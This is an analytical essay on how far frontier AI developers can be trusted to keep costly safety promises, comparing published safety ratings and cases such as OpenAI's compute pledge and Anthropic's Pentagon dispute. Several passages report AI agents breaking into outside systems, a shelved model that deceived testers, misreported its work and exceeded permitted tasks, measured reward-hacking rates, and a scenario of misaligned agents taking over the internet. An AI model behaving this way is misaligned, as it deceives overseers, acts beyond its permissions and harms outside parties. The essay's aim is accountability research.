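# Uneven trustworthiness among frontier AI developers and what it means for safety governance

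## What does it mean to call an AI developer trustworthy?

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four American companies that build the most capable AI systems said, within nine hours, that the industry should slow down (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m., Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, endorsed it in three words an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and that the details needed work.

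Three days later, the same outlet, Axios, published a much more negative assessment, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). It argued that quick oversight was unlikely because few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. The article cites the views of investors, White House officials and business executives but no opinion poll, so it is better evidence of distrust among influential people, often with money at stake, than among the public.

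Both accounts can be right. Leaders can mean what they say even if few people believe them, and people sometimes trust a company that doesn't deserve it. The difference between deserving trust and having it matters because any slowdown among competitors depends on promises that cost money to keep.

### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability then reached. The edges of that definition are loose, but these nine companies matter most here:

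- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company, as OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, which later share issues may have diluted.
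- Google DeepMind makes Gemini. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent, which Google's founders control through shares with extra votes.
- Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg controls it, also through shares with extra votes.
- xAI makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and it has gone by the name SpaceXAI since July, as Engadget reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* (2026) puts Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at about 82%. Ownership may change again: SpaceX and Tesla have set up board committees to explore a merger, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*.
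- Mistral is a French company that belongs to its founders and outside investors.
- DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. The fund's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs it.
- Alibaba, the listed Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

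### What they promise, and where

Developers make most of the promises at issue in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists none from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

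In a typical framework, the developer names a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. It tests its models against that threshold during training and before release. If a model reaches it, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) and adds safeguards against misuse. Under OpenAI's two-level framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

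Some frameworks contain a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing a model until its safeguards are ready. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. xAI's framework covered only release, which leaves a gap because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, the OpenAI agents whose conduct alarmed the industry in July 2026 were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations at the time.

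A pledge may also include a clause that lets the developer relax its safeguards, or not pause, depending on what rivals do. All twelve frameworks provide for revisions, so a developer can stay in compliance by rewriting a commitment before it becomes burdensome. Anyone judging a developer's record therefore has to compare versions of its framework as well as examine its conduct.

The usual place to look for signs that a developer followed its framework is the system card, a report published alongside a new model that describes the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards it added. For agreements, verification means using evidence the developer does not control to establish whether it has kept a commitment. A candid system card helps with that but can't replace it, because the developer writes the card.

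### Trust and trustworthiness

A developer's trustworthiness is how likely it is to keep its safety promises when doing so puts it at a disadvantage and nobody is watching. Trust is another party's belief that the developer is trustworthy, and this belief can be wrong. Misplaced trust leads people to drop precautions they need, while unwarranted distrust can cause an agreement to fail even though every member would have kept it.

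Much of the distrust that Olson describes concerns who would gain power or profit from the proposals, rather than whether the companies would keep their word. The technology investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but did not want a few people to control intelligence, and he noted that the proposals would suit Anthropic's business. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has repeatedly called the push for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to shut out competitors. A slowdown that froze the leading companies' position would have that effect, and they would have good reason to keep a promise that protected their lead. Someone could therefore be certain that all four companies would honour a slowdown and still oppose it on these grounds. Better evidence of trustworthiness would do little to persuade such critics.

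Sacks also made a challenge that does bear on trustworthiness. Berkowitz reports that Sacks in effect dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would show the whole thing was a ploy.

### Intention, competence and constraint

An AI developer's trustworthiness has three parts: whether it wants to keep its promises (intention), whether it is able to (competence), and whether it would be punished for breaking them (constraint).

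A simple inequality shows how they fit together. Let C be what it costs the developer to keep the promise, V the value it places on keeping it for its own sake, p the chance that a breach comes to light, and S the penalty if it does. A developer that is able to keep the promise will do so when

V + pS > C.

V represents intention and pS represents constraint, while competence is a precondition outside the sum. Nobody can fill in these numbers for a real company, but the inequality still clarifies two points. When nobody is watching, p is small, though not zero, because staff resign and talk, and accidents leave traces. Meeting the inequality then depends mostly on V, the quantity outsiders are worst placed to observe. C also varies between promises, so a developer that has kept ten promises requiring little sacrifice has shown rather little about what it will do when one requires a lot.

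Developers often have one part of trustworthiness and lack another, such as intention without competence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei commits Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access close to an employee's. The same essay acknowledges that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's intention is entirely sincere, it still failed to keep its own systems within bounds.

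Competence without intention is probably more common. The leading AI start-ups could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, as the Associated Press observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, published in the Los Angeles Times. Amodei writes that he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023. Anthropic had the means to slow down but not the will, though it broke no promise by carrying on.

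xAI illustrates constraint where the stated intention is thin. In the opening of its framework xAI refers to thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little. California's Senate Bill 53, however, obliges a large frontier developer to publish a framework and to comply with it, whatever its managers would prefer. The catch is that a law of this kind can only enforce what the company wrote down.

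A constraint can also look strong on paper and be weak in practice. When OpenAI restructured, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that a safety committee under the nonprofit could halt the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit also has the sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that the two boards were virtually identical at the time, which is a matter of record. Its further view that the directors largely defer to Altman is a judgement, but even without it, most of the people who would have to punish a breach would also have approved it.

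Anthropic's share prospectus is harder to classify. The company warns investors that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at some cost to shareholders, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* This is some evidence of intention, since a company seeking investors has reasons to keep quiet about such things. It is less useful as a constraint, because it makes caution easier to defend to shareholders but doesn't require managers to be cautious. Meanwhile, C may be rising. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes a company likely to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

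### Whose trust matters

Rivals need to know whether a competitor will hold back if they do. Their situation may be an assurance game, in which each party prefers joint restraint but will hold back only if it expects the others to. Rivals have the expertise to judge one another's work but normally lack access to it. Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. Rivals also care who else does the checking. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator, but Olson reports that industry sceptics think its financial and personal ties to Anthropic make it unacceptable to competitors.

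Governments can compel developers to do what rivals can only request, so they need to trust developers less, provided they use their powers. The US government has so far relied heavily on voluntary promises. In December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. In September, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had objected that independent auditing remains voluntary and under company control until companies settle their commitments and publish them.

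The public has no inside access to AI developers and no power to compel disclosure, so it has to rely on published documents, press reports and people who leave. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that some have dismissed executives' warnings about AI as marketing, which is understandable because the same executives sell the product. A resignation is harder to dismiss. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Giving up his job makes his sincerity more credible, though it doesn't show that he was right. Public distrust also affects the companies through elections. Berkowitz describes legislators discovering, 51 days before the midterms, that they could gain politically by cracking down.

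A developer can convince one of these parties that it is trustworthy without convincing the others. A rival may reject an auditor whom the White House accepts, and a private exchange of models between rivals would give the public no evidence to judge by.

### Why unevenness is its own problem

Suppose an agreement holds only if all five of its members keep it, and suppose they decide independently. If each has an 80% chance of keeping its word, the agreement holds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Now give four members a 95% chance and the fifth a 20% chance. The average is still 80%, but the agreement now holds only about 16% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and independence is a generous assumption: one breach gives the others a reason to follow.)

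Whether every member has to comply depends on the harm. Pollution damage adds up, so the average polluter matters more than the worst one. By contrast, Amodei thinks a swarm of misaligned agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months of his essay. If he is right, one careless developer is enough to cause that harm, and so is one hold-out, a developer that stays outside an agreement the others have joined.

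The remedies differ too. If all developers are about equally unreliable, one strict rule for all of them wastes little effort. If four are reliable and a fifth is not, a rule light enough for the four would do little to change the fifth, while a rule strict enough for the fifth would put the other four through checks they would have passed. The costs of such checks aren't trivial. Altman argued that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) are worth their costs, but described those costs as significant.

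One advantage of unevenness is that pressure on a single company can achieve a lot. Raising the fifth member's chance from 20% to 80% raises the whole agreement's chance from 16% to 65%. In the group where everyone started at 80%, raising one member to 95% raises the agreement's chance only from 33% to 39%. Record-based oversight, which is stricter for developers with worse compliance records, is attractive for this reason. It works only if the overseer can tell which developer is unreliable. A mistake would put the extra checks on a company that didn't need them and leave the unreliable one alone.

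## How do the developers compare in published ratings?

Several organisations already grade AI developers on safety, and an overseer looking for unreliable developers would probably start with those grades. The broadest set comes from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The fourth and latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026.

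### The AI Safety Index

The index covers the nine developers introduced above. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) concerns the tests a company ran for dangerous capabilities and who outside the company checked them.
- Current harms (9) includes scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, safety incidents and military use.
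- Safety frameworks (4) concerns the quality of the published policy.
- Existential safety (4) covers strategy, research and internal controls for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) runs from technical disclosure to lobbying.

Most of the evidence came from public documents. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then gave letter grades for the domains in their field, and each decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. On its scale, an F is worth 0, an A 4.0 and an A+ 4.3.

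The table sets the results beside the overall scores from the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Score, summer 2026 | Grade | Score, winter 2025 | Existential safety, 2026 | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.67 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.31 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.08 | D | Yes |
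| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.10 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 1.12 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | 0.98 | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.17 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 1.02 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | No |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ where its grade table gives a C. The C looks right, because all the other overall grades fit a rule under which a C+ starts at 2.3.)

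The spread is more than two full letter grades, and the largest gap between consecutive companies in the ranking is between Google DeepMind and Meta. No company earned an A in any domain, and the best single grade was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. In existential safety, the highest grade in the table is a D+, and six of the nine companies fail. The text again differs from the table, giving C- as the highest grade. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which scored above the rest only because they had done more research and supported outside researchers.

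Even the top-rated companies have similar gaps in risk assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do harm, on the flagship models the institute assessed. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic leads the other companies, but the reviewers did not think its practices were adequate.

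### What changed between editions

The institute's main finding on trends is that Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. I would put more weight on the scores than on the ranks. In winter 2025 only 0.07 points separated xAI in fourth place from Meta in sixth, so xAI's earlier rank meant little. Its score then fell sharply, by 0.52. DeepSeek's fell by 0.55, but it dropped only one place because it was already near the bottom. Alibaba climbed two places even though its score fell. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C on a difference of 0.03.

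xAI's rating probably fell partly because the company disclosed less. Its grade for information sharing went from C to D, and it did not answer this survey, though it had answered the institute's earlier ones. The institute had also changed the assessment slightly, adding a reviewer and the indicators on safety incidents and military use.

The top scores have barely changed in a year. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. The first edition, in 2024, used 42 indicators and gave Anthropic 2.13, Google DeepMind 1.55 and Meta an F, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Anthropic's score rose between those two editions and then levelled off. Its models became much more capable over the following year, so a flat score is not obviously reassuring.

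### The White House commitments

Much of the index does not measure promise-keeping. A company can earn credit for watermarking its images even if it never promised to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring it. The paper scores the 16 companies that signed the eight voluntary commitments the White House secured in 2023, which cover matters such as adversarial testing, information sharing and security.

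The team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the wording of the original text. They then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, excluding press reports and leaks. Two authors independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the rubric left a fair amount to judgement.

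The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%). Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest with 13.3%. The other five frontier developers compared here did not sign, so they have no scores. The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices.

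Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The results section gives an average of 22.9%, which is too high to match the company scores beside it.) The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

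Some high scores mean less than they seem to. The average for watermarking was 92.2%, largely because companies that make no audio or visual models passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a constructive step even when its other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

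The low scores also need careful interpretation, because a zero means only that the authors found no adequate public evidence. A company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. The 53.3% is therefore the share of indicators for which companies had published evidence the authors considered adequate. Actual compliance could be higher if companies did things they never wrote about, or lower if they wrote about things they did badly.

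### Other rankings

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their training data, computing power, models and users. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were in a middle group. A company's rating depends heavily on what is measured, as IBM scored only 53.3% on the White House commitments.

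SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks themselves. Its July 2025 edition used 65 criteria, and a company scored 0% on any principle its framework didn't mention, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored highest with 35%, followed by OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). The scores are low partly because the standards are demanding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, takes its standards from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

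| Developer | AI Safety Index rank, 2026 | White House commitments, evidence to 2024 | SaferAI framework score, July 2025 | Transparency group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 80.0% | 35% | Middle |
| OpenAI | 2 | 83.3% | 33% | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 76.7% (Google) | 20% | Middle |
| Meta | 4 | 66.7% | 22% | Middle |
| Z.ai | 5 | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | 6 | – | – | Middle |
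| xAI | 7 | – | 18% | Bottom |
| DeepSeek | 8 | – | – | Middle |
| Mistral | 9 | – | – | Bottom |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every column that separates the developers, and xAI is at or near the bottom in every column that scores it. The order in between is less consistent. Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, and DeepSeek fails one rating but is in the same group as Anthropic in another.

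This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the four ratings were independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for the safety-frameworks domain, though the institute's own reviewers do the grading. The White House study and the transparency index share two authors, and the study's method comes from an earlier edition of the index.

Other raters test the models themselves rather than review developers' documents. The security start-up Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions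 in material the model reads, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best. A developer can therefore rank near the bottom on one hazard and at the top on another, depending on which of its models the tester picks.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without added safety filters. The results help customers choose a model and offer some evidence of a developer's competence, but little evidence of whether it would keep an expensive promise.

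### What earns a good grade

Companies get a good deal of credit in these ratings for putting their practices in writing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little.

Anthropic weakened its pause pledge between the winter and summer editions, and one reviewer thought the change had undermined safety frameworks in general. Yet the grade for Anthropic's own framework rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers judged it the most detailed of those published, which may well be correct, but the weakened pledge is more relevant to whether a developer will keep its word.

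A developer could also behave well but score badly because its policies contain few firm commitments. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said this was why Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research.

Answering surveys also helps a company's rating. The five companies that answered the institute's 2026 survey hold the top five places. Participation is itself one of ten indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, it would account for a sixtieth of the total, or at most about 0.07 points. That would be enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 apart, but it could explain only a small part of xAI's fall. The indirect effect may be larger, because the answers supply evidence on whistleblowing and outside testing that isn't otherwise public. Wan and colleagues similarly found that companies that prepared their own transparency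 reports scored considerably higher. The advantage isn't necessarily unfair, since companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to complete surveys and reports.

The weighting of domains affects the ranking most in the lower half of the table. Z.ai and Alibaba rank above xAI partly because they got a C- for current harms and xAI got an F. xAI scored higher than both in risk assessment and safety frameworks, the two domains most closely related to developers' promises about dangerous capabilities. Counting only those two domains would put xAI fifth. Because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed or whether a small gap means anything.

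The raters' own views can also affect the ratings. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A developer could keep all its promises and still lose credit for opposing the ban. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the grades.

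None of this makes the grades wrong. People who worry about a risk tend to study it, and a panel with no opinions on AI safety would probably lack expertise. But a company can easily dismiss a grade it dislikes. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's approach didn't suit the way it develops models. Mistral publishes models for others to download and modify, so its objection has some merit for measures that depend on controlling how people use a model. It is a much weaker excuse for having no safety framework, since Meta had one when it was releasing open models.

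Scrutiny was also uneven. The institute says the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships. Part of the criticism of Anthropic concerned a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system.

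### Have ratings predicted later conduct?

There seems to be no published test of whether any of these ratings predicts how a developer later behaves. Such a test would have little data, because the ratings cover at most nine companies over a few editions, so what follows is closer to anecdote than to validation.

xAI is the best example of a rating that predicted later harm. In winter 2025 it was the only company to receive an F for current harms. In the next edition, reviewers cited reports that its chatbot had mass-produced child sexual abuse material and that people had used it to "nudify" others, including minors. But the current harms grade is based on how products behave, so this example is better evidence that past harm predicts future harm than that policy grades do.

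Transparency ratings have been poor predictors even of later transparency ratings. Among the six companies that the transparency index has scored every year, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second-to-last. Wan and colleagues had changed many of the indicators by then, which may account for some of the reversal, but Meta's score also halved in a single year.

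The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and its reviewers put OpenAI first for risk assessment. In July, OpenAI's agents caused the incident that alarmed the industry, and Anthropic, which ranked first overall, later acknowledged less serious incidents of its own. These incidents do not necessarily mean the ranking was wrong. The leading companies run the most capable models and test them hardest, which gives their systems more opportunities to do damage. They also disclose more, so a company near the bottom of the table could have had a similar incident without anyone outside finding out.

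The reviewers' written comments were more informative than their overall grades, which averaged six domains and so obscured the warning most relevant to the July incident. The reviewers had warned that developers were neglecting the risks of using models internally before release, and noted that outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after a period of broad internal use. The July incident also involved models that were still inside the company.

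A proper test would take the grades from one edition and then track whether each developer kept its promises when doing so required a sacrifice, using evidence the developers did not supply.

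## Which costly promises have the developers kept or broken?

A kept promise is evidence of reliability only if an unreliable developer would probably have broken it. Publishing a statement of safety principles is easy, so careful and careless companies both do it. Cancelling a finished model to honour a promise can cost a company a great deal of money, and many companies would not do it.

Some invented numbers make this more exact. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Reliable developers keep 99% of their cheap promises and 90% of their expensive ones, while unreliable developers keep 97% and 30%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives these results:

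| What the developer does | Chance that it is reliable |
|---|---|
| Keeps a cheap promise | 50.5% |
| Keeps an expensive promise | 75% |
| Breaks an expensive promise | 12.5% |
| Breaks a cheap promise | 25% |

Almost all developers keep promises that are easy to keep, so breaking one lowers the estimate of a developer's trustworthiness far more than keeping one raises it. A late safety document is therefore worth recording, even though publishing on time is only weak evidence of trustworthiness. The cause of a delay may be disorganisation rather than bad faith, but a disorganised company is also a risky partner.

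In the earlier inequality, V + pS > C, C is the net cost the developer expected when it made the decision. If managers expected good publicity to make up for the lost sales, C was small and the test was easy. If they didn't expect the publicity, the test was as hard as it looked.

### The Seoul commitments

The closest thing to a common test is the set of commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, to follow them, and to be open about how they did so. Gallagher describes how well companies have kept these promises in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies and campaigns for stricter rules, though she reports the companies' replies.

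Publishing a framework was the easy part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when they signed, so they had almost nothing new to do. Meta published its framework on time, and xAI published late. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) also signed, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a framework.

Following a safety framework can be expensive, because it may require a company to delay a product while rivals sell theirs. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a company has followed its framework. Most disputes since the Seoul summit have been about whether a rule applied to a particular model, and the company that wrote the rule has made the final decision.

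### OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. This is one of the most expensive promises a developer can make, because the developer needs the same chips to train its next model and serve its customers. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that share. Quartz, summarising the same reporting, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into a four-year programme, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

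The size of the shortfall depends on what OpenAI meant. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, over four years. One person told Fortune that OpenAI never settled whether this meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Tech Brew cites a New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That would fall short of even 5%, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI's computing power was growing and the percentages may refer to different totals.

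Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people. When Leike left, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which supports the general account but not the figures. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. The pledge was probably broken, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much computing power the team used.

The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then released former employees from the restriction. The agreements didn't break any published safety promise, but they made breaches less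 likely to become public. Earlier silence from former employees is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promises.

A more recent dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded the wording was clear.

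Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, its reading makes the promise weak. The safeguards would depend on long-range autonomy, a capability that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure.

OpenAI's best evidence of restraint came seven months later, on 28 September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the trade-off behind the decision: OpenAI wanted a model that wouldn't give up on hard tasks, but persistence also made it more likely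 to continue without permission.

When OpenAI shelved the model, it gave up a flagship release on the eve of its developer conference, while competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. But the next day it introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price, so customers still had something new to buy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation.

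A company that cared only about sales might also have held the model back, because a model that misreports its own work is a poor product. Businesses that let a model act on their behalf need to know what it did, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for agents that had broken into outside systems. OpenAI still deserves credit for not selling a model that was evidently finished, but the decision shows only that it was willing to accept a delay of weeks, not that it would accept a lasting loss.

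### Anthropic

Anthropic accepted a larger penalty in its dispute with the Pentagon than any other developer is known to have accepted. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, insisted that its AI suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of people in the United States or weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Amodei objected to the surveillance on principle. He objected to the weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable, and he accepted that such weapons might eventually prove critical for defence.

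According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. By his account, the two sides disagreed more about who sets the limits than about what the military planned to do.

Anthropic knew the risk when it refused. Amodei's statement lists three threats: removal from the department's systems, designation as a "supply chain risk", and use of the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its restrictions. The government made the supply chain designation in March. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Rao was supporting a lawsuit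 and had reason to stress the damage, but the expected cost could have been high even if his estimate was inaccurate.

Two courts have since disagreed about why the government imposed the penalty. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one of the two designations to be "unlawful retaliation". In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which rests on a different statute with a broader definition of risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the majority's view that the order followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and was unrelated to its public advocacy.

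The disagreement affects what the episode shows about Anthropic. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic could have escaped the penalty by accepting the term, so the penalty resulted entirely from holding to its limits. If the California judge is right, a quieter refusal might have drawn a lighter penalty, and part of the penalty resulted from speaking out. The appeal is unfinished. The appeals judges split two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

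The refusal also brought in customers. Fortune (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, and that the app overtook ChatGPT and Gemini in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. Anthropic later said its annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, according to Quartz. Much of that growth probably had nothing to do with the dispute, and Anthropic could hardly have counted on it in February. But its managers now know that defying the Pentagon can be popular, so another refusal would be weaker evidence.

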